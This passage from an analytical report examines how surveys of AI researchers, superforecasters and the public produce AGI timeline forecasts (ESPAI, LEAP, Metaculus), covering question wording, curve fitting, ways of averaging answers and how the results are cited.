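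### Looser definitions of HLMI

HLMI and FAOL are both very demanding milestones. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the 2016 ESPAI, asked the American public about less demanding ones. Their results appear in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* (2019), a chapter of a report on public attitudes to AI. Both of their surveys used the fixed-years form.

| Definition | Respondents | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
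|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each | 2,000 Americans | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| Computer systems complete tasks and make decisions as successfully as the average human | Mechanical Turk workers in a 2017 pilot | 44% | 62% | 83% |

When processed in the same way as the 2016 ESPAI answers, the main survey's answers give a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, 35 years earlier than the researchers' 2061. Zhang and Dafoe did not think the looser definition was responsible. They argued that the difference was too large and that their pilot had found similar results with ESPAI's own definition.

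Both arguments are weak. In the 2016 ESPAI, the HLMI and FAOL forecasts were 75 years apart although the definitions are nearly equivalent, so changes in wording and context can move a forecast by far more than 35 years. The definition that GovAI quotes from the pilot also requires only the performance of an average person, while ESPAI's requires machines that beat human workers at every task and cost less. The pilot therefore compares one loose definition with another. The results differ by only five to ten percentage points, and even that gap could come from the year or from the use of Mechanical Turk.

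Some of the gap between public and expert forecasts probably comes from a real difference of opinion. GovAI also cites a 2018 study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh that surveyed both groups. The median AI expert gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061, while the median reader of a news article about AI gave it the same chance by 2039. But none of these surveys gave the public ESPAI's strict definition, so we can't tell how much of the 35-year gap comes from who was asked and how much from the wording.

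By 2026 some researchers thought AI had already met a loose definition of AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in October the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. By that standard, 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. When Cybernews raised the definition to a system far better than the best human experts across many intellectual fields, only 5.9% said it existed.

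The sample is small, and almost two years of progress separate it from the last ESPAI round, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference between the two surveys is due to the definition. Within the Cybernews survey, at least, using a more demanding definition cut the share of respondents who thought AI had already met it by almost three quarters.

### Which of the two results people cite

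Most readers hear about only one of ESPAI's two dates, the one for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at the 20 works on the first two pages of Google Scholar's list of citations to the preprint on the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a figure for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The six include papers on catastrophic risk and on how advanced AI might affect interest rates, where the 69-year gap between the two dates could change the conclusion.

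The twenty works are a small sample, chosen by search ranking rather than at random. Still, if each of the six that reported a single milestone had been equally likely to report either one, the chance of all six reporting HLMI would have been 1 in 64. The headline of at least one prominent press article, VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, also gives only the HLMI result.

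Citing the HLMI date can be reasonable, because HLMI is closer than FAOL to what most people mean by AGI and more than twice as many respondents answered the HLMI question. The HLMI date also agrees better with other forecasts. Grace and colleagues compare their results with several judgment-based forecasts, whose median years ranged from 2031 to 2060, all earlier than the FAOL date. This agreement is a weak reason to trust the HLMI date, though, because most of those forecasters also answered a direct question about advanced AI without first considering a list of jobs.

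Adamczewski worries that two separate results let readers pick whichever suits the view they already hold, and he would combine them into one estimate. The organizers have been open about the later date. The abstract of the paper on the 2023 survey gives both dates, and AI Impacts noted in the first item on its list of findings, when it announced the survey to the public, that the two questions "got very different answers".

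## How three answers per person become one headline year

AI Impacts calculated the 2023 survey's headline forecast, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, from the answers of about 1,700 people, each of whom gave three numbers. The analysts cleaned the answers, fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves and gave the two forms of the question equal weight. Some of their choices could have moved the forecast by years or decades, while others that look just as important hardly affect it.

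### Cleaning the answers

Whichever form it comes from, a complete answer is three dates with a probability for each, and the analysts treat all such answers alike.

For 2023, Grace and colleagues began with 17,793 answers about milestones of all kinds and removed about 8%. The largest group removed was 568 incomplete answers. Nearly all the rest had probabilities that fell over time or suspiciously added up to 100%, and a few contained no usable number.

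The analysts corrected other answers. They read "<20" as 20. Where the form asked for a number of years, they treated any answer between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtracted 2023, so "2033" became 10. A respondent who really meant 2,500 years would go into the data as 477, but such cases are probably rare.

Answers of "never" are harder to handle because fitting a curve requires numbers. In 2022 the analysts replaced them with the largest number of years any other respondent had given. In 2023 they used 100 million years, and they report that the exact figure didn't affect the results.

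### Fitting a curve to three points

The analysts need a whole curve for each person because the two forms produce points in different places. They also need curves to compare rounds, since "in 20 years" meant 2036 in the first survey and 2043 in the third. They have used the gamma curve since 2016. It gives the cumulative probability after *t* years as:

F(*t*) = [1 / Γ(*k*)] × ∫ *u*^(*k*−1) e^(−*u*) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to *t*/θ

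Two numbers control this curve. The scale θ, measured in years, stretches or compresses it over time. The shape *k* determines what happens to the hazard rate, which stays constant if *k* is 1, rises if *k* is larger and falls if *k* is smaller. Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 100%. For each respondent, the analysts choose the *k* and θ that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

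[F(*t*₁) − *p*₁]² + [F(*t*₂) − *p*₂]² + [F(*t*₃) − *p*₃]²

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and *t*₃ are the respondent's three dates, and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities that go with them.

The analysts can adjust only two numbers, so they can make the curve pass through two points but can't control its height at the third. Sometimes the curve comes close to the third point anyway. In 2023 the median answers in the fixed-probabilities form were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma curve through the first two reaches 90% after just over 52 years. But someone who answered 5, 20 and 500 years would get practically the same curve. That person sees a 10% chance that HLMI takes more than 500 years, but under the curve the chance is less than one in a billion.

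The gamma curve also builds in two assumptions that respondents may not share. Its hazard rate can't rise and then fall, although the 2023 medians from the fixed-years form have that pattern. It also always climbs to 100%, so a person who thinks HLMI may never arrive enters the average as someone certain that it will. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 50, and writes "never" for 90%. The best-fitting curve passes through the first two points and reaches practically 100% long before the year 100,000,000. The analysts would get the same curve if they replaced "never" with 100,000 years instead, which helps explain why the choice of figure made no difference.

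Adamczewski looked at the individual fits from 2023. The typical one was acceptable, but he estimates that more than 15% were extremely poor. In his worst examples, the curve passed exactly through two points and was far from the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent put the 90% date 150 years away, but the fitted curve gave a probability of 99.98% for that date.

Squared errors are the reason for this pattern. A curve that is too high at a 90% point can be wrong by ten percentage points at most, so the penalty stays small however extreme the curve becomes. Adamczewski recommends a different measure, log loss, which for each point is:

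−[*p* ln F(*t*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − F(*t*))]

Changing a respondent's 90% to 99.98% gives about the same squared error as changing 50% to 60%. But its log loss, measured as the excess over a perfect match, is about 26 times as large, because the change cuts the chance of a later date from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000.

Yet when Adamczewski switched to log loss, the average curve barely changed. Nor did it change much when he tried other standard families of curves and a "flexible" kind, from his own commercial software, that passes through all three points. He published his code in *espai*, a public repository under the user name tadamcz, where anyone can repeat the comparison with a different curve or error measure.

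He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason must be that most of the fits were already acceptable. Averaging may also reduce the effect. If 15% of the curves are ten percentage points too high at some date, the average is only 1.5 points too high.

### Dates that the respondent never gave

All of those curves have to roughly match the answers people gave, but they can vary much more at dates or probabilities that respondents said nothing about.

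Take someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, which was the median answer in the fixed-years form in 2023. The simplest gamma curve has a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1), and the formula reduces to:

F(*t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/θ)

For the curve to reach 50% at 40 years, θ must be 40 / ln 2, or about 58 years. The curve then reaches 90% after θ × ln 10, or about 133 years. The respondent never named a 90% date, but people in the other group did, and their median answer was 50 years.

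If one person gave all three median answers (10%, 30% and 50%), the best-fitting gamma curve would have a slightly rising hazard rate rather than a constant one. It would reach 90% after roughly 110 years, which is still more than twice the 50 years that people gave when the survey asked for a 90% date.

The lower a person's probabilities are, the more of their forecast comes from the formula. With a constant hazard, a 10% chance of HLMI within 40 years implies a 50% chance within 263 years. Answers of 0% for every date narrow the forecast even less, because any gamma curve that stays near zero for the first 50 years fits them, whether it reaches 50% in the year 3000 or the year 3,000,000. In 2023, at least 15% of the fixed-years group answered 0% for every date when asked about full automation of labor (FAOL).

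The questionnaire accidentally used a 40-year date for HLMI, and AI Impacts (2022) kept it for the second round. As a result, analysts have to extrapolate from an earlier date for HLMI than for any other milestone. Even the organizers have confused the dates on the form, which Grace and colleagues describe as 10, 25 and 50 years in the paper on the 2016 survey.

Keeping the mistake makes the rounds easier to compare, but nobody who gets the fixed-years form gives an estimate for HLMI between 40 and 50 years away. It also makes HLMI harder to compare with FAOL, because the two questions share only the 10-year and 20-year dates. To compare them at 50 years, an analyst has to read the HLMI probability off a fitted curve.

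### Averaging the curves

Grace (2022) calls the individual curves "attempted reconstructions" of what people believe. The analysts combine them into an aggregate forecast by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline year is the one in which this forecast reaches 50%.

The mean is sensitive to a minority with strong views. If a fifth of respondents give a 50% chance by some date and everybody else gives 0%, the mean is 10%. The aggregate can therefore reach 10% sooner than the typical respondent expects. In 2016 it reached 10% after nine years, while the median 10% date was 15 years away in one form and 20 years away in the other.

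Skeptics hold the mean down at the other end of the curve. When Adamczewski reran the original method on the 2023 data, the FAOL forecast reached 50% in 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116, but did not reach 80% until 2843. The mean can't rise above 80% while a fifth of the individual curves are still close to zero. Some of those curves belong to people who answered 0% for every date, so 2843 may reflect the fitting procedure as much as anyone's opinion.

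Averaging people's dates instead of their probabilities would be worse. Müller and Bostrom reported both the median and the mean of the years their respondents chose:

| Probability of HLMI | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 |

Their form accepted any year up to 5000. In a group of 100 people, changing one answer from 2040 to 5000 would move the mean by about 30 years. In ESPAI, a few answers of "never" move the mean much further.

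Some forecasting researchers recommend a third method, the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasters give 1% and 10%. If the first changes to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The larger drop makes sense if the first forecaster has good reason to be so confident. But a single answer of 0% pulls the result down to 0%, and many ESPAI respondents answer 0% or 100%.

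Adamczewski got around this by capping the extreme answers. The geometric mean was close to the ordinary mean only when he raised every probability below about 10% to that level and lowered every one above 90% to 90%. In effect, the published method barely distinguishes a 10% chance from a one-in-a-thousand chance. He finds this odd, because half of the respondents are asked for the dates at which HLMI becomes 10% and 90% likely.

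He uses the median for his own estimate, which gives the same curve whether an analyst applies it to years or to probabilities. The median gives lower probabilities than the mean for early dates and higher ones for late dates. Suppose 60% of respondents give a 5% chance by 2040 and the other 40% give 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 31%. If the first group gives 95% by 2100 and the second gives 75%, the median is 95% and the mean is 87%.

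Either average can be reasonable. The mean gives the probability for a reader who trusts every respondent equally and doesn't know which is right, so disagreement makes the forecast more uncertain. The median describes the respondent in the middle and leaves out the disagreement. Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

Whichever average a chart shows, readers can easily mistake the precision of the curve for agreement among researchers. The narrow band on the published charts, labeled as a 95% confidence interval, shows how much the average might change if AI Impacts drew a new sample of researchers. A band that contained 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart.

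### Equal weight for the two forms

Grace and colleagues give both forms of the question equal weight in one combined curve because they don't know which form is more accurate. They average the probabilities rather than the two headline years, so the result is 2047 and not the midpoint between 2040 and 2057.

Different weights would have given a different year:

| Weight on the fixed-probabilities form | Weight on the fixed-years form | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely |
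|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2040 |
| 75% | 25% | about 2043 |
| 50% | 50% | 2047 |
| 25% | 75% | about 2052 |
| 0% | 100% | 2057 |

The years for the 75% and 25% weights are rough estimates based on straight lines between the known points on each curve. Counting every respondent equally would change almost nothing, because the two groups were nearly the same size.

If one form turns out to be right, equal weighting puts the headline year off by seven or ten years, whereas choosing the wrong form would put it off by 17. Using the same weights in every round also means that a change in the headline reflects a change in people's answers. But a reader who sees only the combined year can't tell how far apart the two groups were.

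### One estimate for tasks and occupations

Adamczewski would also pool the answers to the HLMI and FAOL questions. Because more people answered the HLMI question, he resamples the FAOL answers so that the two milestones count equally. He then takes the median of the flexible curves.

| 2023 forecast | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
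| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's pooled estimate | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The pooled estimate puts the HLMI headline year 26 years later. Adamczewski found that his method and the original give very similar 50% years when he applies them to each milestone separately, so nearly all of this shift comes from adding the FAOL answers.

The median mainly affects the other two columns. The pooled forecast takes 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for HLMI and 792 for FAOL under the original method. Its 80% date is earlier than either of the originals, even though half of its data come from the question with much later answers. Individual forecasts varied widely, with the middle half of respondents giving probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. Adamczewski recommends showing this range on the chart because readers could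 otherwise easily conclude that researchers are fairly sure about the timing.

He rates each of his changes by how much it matters and how confident he is that it is an improvement:

| Change | Effect | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curves that match all three points | Minimal | High |
| Median instead of mean | High | Very low |
| One estimate for HLMI and FAOL | High | Moderate |
| Showing the range of opinion | High, for readers' understanding | Very high |

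The original method therefore has a technical flaw, but it barely changes the forecast. The forecast depends much more on how the analysts combine answers from people who disagree, and he is least sure of his answer to that question.

He favors pooling because he worries that readers will otherwise pick whichever date they prefer, and because he sees HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question. If inconsistent answers were a reason not to combine the two questions, he argues, AI Impacts shouldn't combine the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms either.

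He says a purist might object that expert opinion is "undefined or unstable" if a small change in wording moves the forecast by decades, and that averaging unstable answers doesn't make them more meaningful. He replies that scientists routinely combine things that are only partly alike, and that analysts can publish the separate results as well.

The comparison with the two forms is weaker than Adamczewski suggests, because both forms ask about the same event, while some respondents may see HLMI and FAOL as different events. If they do, 2073 is not a forecast of either one. He also chose to weight HLMI and FAOL equally. If he had counted each answer once, HLMI would have made up 69% of the pool and the date would have been earlier.

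Pooling is still a fair way to summarize the whole survey in a sentence, as long as the separate dates appear next to the pooled one. It is less useful to someone who needs a forecast of a particular event, such as an economist studying when machines could take over the last jobs. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds, but the 2024 survey results still included separate dates for HLMI and FAOL.

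## Other ways of asking, and whether they help

ESPAI's questions collect only three answers from each person, so analysts have to guess much of that person's probability curve. The format also works poorly for people who doubt that AGI will arrive. Researchers have tried several other designs. Most deal with the problem they were meant to fix, but some produce numbers that are easier to misquote than ESPAI's.

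### Whether, then when

In spring 2026, LEAP split its AGI question in two. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then forecast when this would happen, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert answered 80% to the first part. On timing, the experts' median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also answered 80% to the first part, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

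These years apply only if the panel does reach agreement before 2100. The overall probability for any year is the product of the two answers:

P(by year *t*) = P(before 2100) × P(by year *t*, if before 2100)

| Year | Probability if it happens before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Since 62.5% is halfway between the answers for 2050 and 2065, a straight line puts the overall 50% date in about 2057, seven years after the year the median expert named. A smoother curve gives nearly the same result. Someone who expected a constant hazard rate of 2.2% a year from spring 2026 would also say 80% before 2100, and would give conditional dates of about 2036, 2050 and 2068. Their overall 50% date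 would be 2058.

The size of the correction depends on the answer to the first part. With the experts' conditional years, it would be:

| Probability before 2100 | Year in which the overall probability reaches 50% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2050 |
| 90% | 2053 |
| 80% | 2057 |
| 67% | 2065 |
| 50% | 2100 |

Below 50%, the forecast has no median year before 2100 at all.

The calculation multiplies two group medians, which may come from different people. In this invented panel of three, it gives the wrong answer:

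| Panelist | Before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall, by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 45% |

The medians of the first two columns multiply to 40%, but the median panelist's own probability is 45%, so 2057 is only an estimate. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

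The two-part form works better for people who think AGI may never arrive. In ESPAI, someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of never arriving can only honestly answer "never" when asked for the date by which it is 90% likely, and hardly anyone writes that. In LEAP, the same person can answer 80% and then give dates without contradiction. Analysts also don't have to fit a curve that rises to 100% regardless of what the person believes. However, the form doesn't separate AGI after 2100 from no AGI ever, because the remaining 20% covers both.

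The drawback is that the prominent year is not the overall forecast. Even the institute's own heading gives 2050 as the median forecast without saying that it is conditional. The text underneath states the condition, but anyone who reads only the heading will take away a date about seven years too early.

Nobody yet knows whether splitting the question also changes what people believe when they answer. The first part could make panelists think about obstacles, and in the second they have to assume success. LEAP's overall date of about 2057 is 15 years later than the 2042 date for HLMI in ESPAI's 2024 round, but the surveys differ in respondents and definitions as well as format. Only a randomized comparison within one survey would isolate the effect of format.

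### Questions that a panel will settle

No official body determines when AGI has arrived, so a survey that will score its forecasters has to specify in advance who will judge. The 2022 tournament chose one philosopher, Nick Bostrom. LEAP uses a majority of its own panel, so the result depends less on one person's views.

If AGI counts as having arrived only when most of a panel agrees that it has, panelists must forecast their colleagues' judgments as well as the technology. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 might answer 2050 because they expect colleagues to take five years to agree that it has arrived. Another might expect the panel to agree too early and answer 2042. The agreement rule can also change the date when nothing about AI changes. If 45% of panelists accept that AGI exists in one year and 55% do in the next, AGI counts as arriving in the second year, even though most panelists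 didn't change their minds. A panel that began in 2025 may also have no members left to consult in 2065.

The rule probably makes LEAP's dates later on balance. The definition requires a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Checking every such occupation would take time, and one occupation where the system still fell short would give doubters a reason to say the definition had not been met.

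### Predicting which scenario the panel will choose

LEAP's 2025 question about three scenarios for the end of 2030 drew a second criticism, besides the complaint that even the slow scenario was too fast. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prizewinning novels, outperforms any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* originally gave the average expert's probability for this scenario as 23%.

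The panelists had not given probabilities. The question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. Three people could all answer 23% for "rapid" while holding very different views:

| Forecaster | Chance that progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it is | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
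| A | 23% | 100% | 0% | 23% |
| B | 40% | 50% | 5% | 23% |
| C | 0% | does not apply | 23% | 23% |

For each person, the expected share is *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*, where *p* is the chance of rapid progress and *a* and *b* are the two shares. LEAP collected the expected share but not *p*, *a* or *b*, so an analyst can't calculate *p* from it. Only forecaster A's answer happens to equal *p*.

A could also sensibly answer 0% instead of 23%, because A thinks the most likely outcome is that nobody chooses "rapid". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* illustrates this with a volcano. If you think there is a 51% chance that it will erupt by 2050, and you are asked what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that it has erupted, the natural answer is 100%. If you think the chance is 49%, the natural answer is 0%. Which answer earns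 the best score depends on the scoring rule. If the rule is based on squared errors, the best answer is the average of the possible outcomes (23% for A). If it is based on absolute errors, the best answer is the median (0%). Few people filling in a long survey would work this out.

The institute accepted the criticism, and by December 2, 2025, it had changed the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This corrects the description but can't recover the probability of the rapid scenario, which most readers wanted to know.

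One LEAP report author defended the design, arguing that asking about the panel's later choice draws on a whole group's judgment and lets the question be resolved, so the institute can reward accurate forecasters. The author also argued that a fuller set of scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, and that LEAP has many other questions for readers who dislike this one. This second argument is fair, but the first only justifies using the panel as a judge, not asking forecasters what share of the panel will choose each scenario. The institute could have asked for the probability that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice and scored the answers just as easily.

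It did use that wording in another survey, which started in October 2025, before the criticism appeared. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public how likely each of the three scenarios was to be an expert panel's most common choice. The paper compares the answers with those from a LEAP wave in February 2026. The table gives medians, with the range of the middle half of answers in parentheses.

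| Scenario and group | Economic survey | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, all experts | 30% (18–60%) | 24% (12–31%) |
| Slow, superforecasters | 41% (30–66%) | 26% (15–34%) |
| Slow, public | 30% (20–60%) | 28% (20–35%) |
| Rapid, all experts | 10% (5–20%) | 20% (10–30%) |
| Rapid, superforecasters | 10% (5–15%) | 15% (10–28%) |
| Rapid, public | 19% (5–25%) | 20% (15–29%) |

The paper suggests that differences in timing and in the mix of respondents could explain why LEAP's experts gave the rapid scenario more weight. Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic survey and 23% in LEAP. But neither explanation fits the public's answers very well. The public's medians are nearly the same in both surveys, but a quarter of the public gave the slow scenario at least 60% in one survey and at least 35% in the other.

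The wording could produce this pattern if LEAP still asked for shares in February. Someone who is 60% sure that "slow" will be the most common choice might expect 50% of the panel to choose it if they are right and 20% if they are wrong, which gives an expected share of 38%. Predicted shares bunch together because panels rarely agree, so forecasters look less sure than they are.

The economic survey was also flawed, because its instructions included the average forecasts of LEAP's experts, so respondents' answers may not have been independent. Those averages were 29.8% for slow progress, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid. The median expert then answered 30%, 50% and 10%. The first two answers are close to the averages shown, but they are also popular round numbers, so they don't prove that people copied what they read.

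### Asking how far AI will have come

A survey can also name a date and ask what AI will be able to do by then. LEAP's spring 2026 wave did this for METR's benchmark of software tasks, in addition to asking when models would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time. Panelists estimated the length, in human working time, of the tasks the best model would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026. The best model's figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began on April 20.

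With both answers, we can calculate the speed of progress that each group expected, using:

doubling time = time elapsed / log₂(later task length / earlier task length)

| Group | Task length at the end of 2026 | Year for eight hours | Doubling time until the end of 2026 | Doubling time after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 | 7 months | 2.4 to 3.2 years |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 7 months | 10 to 20 months |
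| Public | 3 hours | 2037 | 8 months | 7 to 8 years |

The last column gives a range because "2030" could mean the beginning or the end of the year. The experts' two medians imply that progress would continue at about one doubling every seven months until December and then slow by a factor of at least four. The public's medians imply a tenfold slowdown.

Panelists may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three groups expected it to begin just when the first question's deadline passed. More likely, many panelists answered the question about 2026 by extending the recent trend, and answered the other from a general sense of how far off such things are. Panelists gave the slower forecast when asked for a year, whereas in ESPAI people who name years give earlier forecasts than people who name probabilities. The comparison can't show whether the format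 or the longer horizon was responsible. Still, asking about one trend in two ways can expose a tension in a survey's answers.

LEAP has also asked about AI's effect on society by 2040 without specifying a milestone. Panelists divide 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. In spring 2026, the experts on average gave 35% to level 8 (a "technology of the century" like electricity), 24% to level 9 (which includes agriculture), and 11% to level 10 (which includes the rise of humans).

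The panel had answered the same question nine months earlier, so the institute could compare each person's answers. Among the 264 people who took part both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. ESPAI's results don't show as directly whether forecasts changed because people changed their minds or because different people responded.

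The scale's weakness is that nobody can measure a level. Its vagueness avoids arguments over definitions when experts answer, but people using the results can still disagree about what a level means. The experts gave a combined 35% to levels 9 and 10 by 2040, but their answers to the two-part AGI question imply only about a 22% chance of AGI by then. The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, which could explain some of the difference. Experts may also think AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

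### Letting people see and correct their answers

If people contradict themselves by accident, the obvious remedy is to show them the contradiction. The economic survey did this on a fairly large scale. Participants forecast GDP growth and other quantities overall and then under each of the three scenarios. Because one of the scenarios has to happen, the overall forecast must lie between the lowest and highest scenario forecasts. Someone who expects growth of 2% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.5% with rapid progress can't consistently expect 4% overall.

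The researchers checked every answer against this rule and six looser ones. They emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers had failed a check, explained the problem and invited them to revise, but did not contact members of the public. Revising was optional, and people who reported spending substantial time on the review could receive another $50. Afterward, the researchers removed any forecasts that still broke the rule about the range.

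For GDP growth, the final charts included 146 of the 159 experts and superforecasters and 261 of the 401 members of the public, losses of 8% and 35%. For the share of people in the labor force, the losses were 11% and 44%. The emails presumably explain some of this difference, but the experts may also have made fewer mistakes to begin with. The researchers would have had to withhold feedback from a random half of the experts to find out how much it helped.

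The group forecasts hardly changed. Economists' median forecast for annual GDP growth under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3% for 2030, and their overall forecast stayed at 2.5%. AI experts' forecast for labor force participation in 2050 under rapid progress fell from 55% to 54%. These changes are the combined effect of the revisions and the removals. Their small size suggests that the contradictory answers were mostly noise that canceled out in the median. None of these long-range forecasts can be checked for accuracy until 2030.

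This is only mildly encouraging for AGI surveys. Removing contradictions has little effect when the mistakes go in both directions, but the gap between ESPAI's two forms goes in one direction. If the same people answered both forms and reconciled their answers, the group forecast from at least one form would have to change.

Suppose someone says that HLMI will be 50% likely in 20 years and, a few questions later, gives it a 30% chance within 20 years. The survey could show both answers on one chart and ask which is closer to what the person thinks. If most people kept the date and raised the probability, that would suggest that the fixed-years form makes people understate their expectations. If most kept the probability and moved the date to 35 or 40 years, the error would seem to come from the fixed-probabilities form. Many might choose a point between their two answers, which would make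 their forecasts consistent but reveal little about what they believed. Randomizing the order of the questions would show whether people defend whichever answer they gave first.

Feedback can also pressure people to conform. One of the economic survey's checks flagged anyone who expected faster AI progress to move an outcome in the opposite direction from what more than 85% of participants expected. These people held a minority opinion but had not contradicted themselves. The researchers wanted to catch typing errors and told participants to keep forecasts that reflected their beliefs. Even so, an email pointing out an unusual answer may persuade some people to abandon a view they had good reasons for.

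Showing respondents a whole curve on the screen is a lighter form of feedback. A respondent who enters three points can see where the software puts the 90% date and move it, so analysts no longer have to extrapolate from a 40-year answer. But people who have never thought about 2090 will probably accept whatever the software draws. The default shape then influences the result much as the analysts' gamma curve does in ESPAI, except that it appears in the data as the respondent's own opinion.

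The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a protocol for small groups of experts working with a trained facilitator. The experts review the evidence and privately write down a plausible range, a median and usually the quartiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each person's numbers and displays the curves together, and the experts explain their differences. They then look for one curve that might represent the beliefs of a rational, impartial observer who had heard the discussion. Finally, the facilitator reads back some of what that curve implies, such as the chance that AGI arrives in the next five years, and lets the experts adjust the curve.

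This process would usually catch and correct a misread question, or a forecast that nearly rules out AGI in one decade for no reason. But a facilitator can't hold this conversation with 1,700 people. With only a dozen participants, the result also depends heavily on who is invited and who talks most, and the single agreed curve doesn't show how far apart they were at the start. For AGI, SHELF would be better for finding out why experts disagree than for measuring what the field believes.

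LEAP's standing panel seems well suited to testing some of these methods. But the institute doesn't appear to have published the framing tests that one of its report's authors promised in November 2025, and its summary of the spring 2026 wave doesn't mention any.

### Forecasting platforms

Forecasting websites use both basic forms of question. On Metaculus, where users compete for accuracy, they answer a question about a date by giving a full probability curve over a range of dates. Prediction markets, where people bet money, more often offer separate yes-or-no contracts for different deadlines.

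Markets penalize one kind of contradiction, which is treating AGI as less likely to arrive by a later date than by an earlier one. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 costs 45 cents, and one for arrival by 2035 costs only 40 cents. A trader can buy "yes" for 2035 at 40 cents and "no" for 2030 at 55 cents, spending 95 cents in total. If AGI arrives by 2030, the first contract pays $1. If it arrives after 2035 or never, the second pays $1. If it arrives in between, both pay. The trader profits in every case, and others who notice the opportunity will make the same trades until the prices are consistent.

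This works less well for distant dates. A guaranteed five cents is a poor return if the money stays locked up until the 2030s, so a small contradiction can last. More importantly, traders can make this guaranteed profit only when the market gives a later date a lower probability than an earlier one. Both ESPAI groups gave probabilities that rise with later dates, so a market could settle on either set without giving anyone a risk-free profit.

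*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that Metaculus forecasts for "weak" and "strong" AGI have shortened from about 50 years to about five, counted from 2025. The newer forecasts are far earlier than ESPAI's date for HLMI, but Metaculus uses its own criteria for both milestones, and its forecasters are self-selected. The difference is therefore almost no evidence of how the form of the question affects forecasts.

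Comparing a date question with a series of by-year questions that have identical criteria would be fairer, but still not a good comparison, because users can usually see the crowd's forecast and can copy their answer from one question to the other. The two formats could therefore produce similar forecasts on the platform even if people answering independently would give dates decades apart. To test the effect of the wording, a platform would have to hide the crowd's forecast and assign users to one format at random, as ESPAI does.

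### What to check before quoting a timeline

The first thing to check is exactly which event is being forecast, including any fine print. The main text of the institute's post on the spring 2026 wave defines AGI by the professional at the 90th percentile and sets a limit on cost. A footnote describes it as a system that outperforms "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks" and gives no cost limit. Someone who uses the footnote's definition will attach the forecast to a different milestone.

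It also helps to know what forecasters think reaching the milestone would mean. In early 2026, LEAP asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. The median superforecaster said 2028, two years before the median expert, and the institute's blog post called superforecasters the most bullish group. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the post left out an important passage from the full report. In that passage, many forecasters said an AI win would prove little, because the human baseline dates from 2024, many questions favor systems with quick access to data, and developers get repeated attempts. Good Judgment has a stake in the argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the passage it quotes comes from the institute's report.

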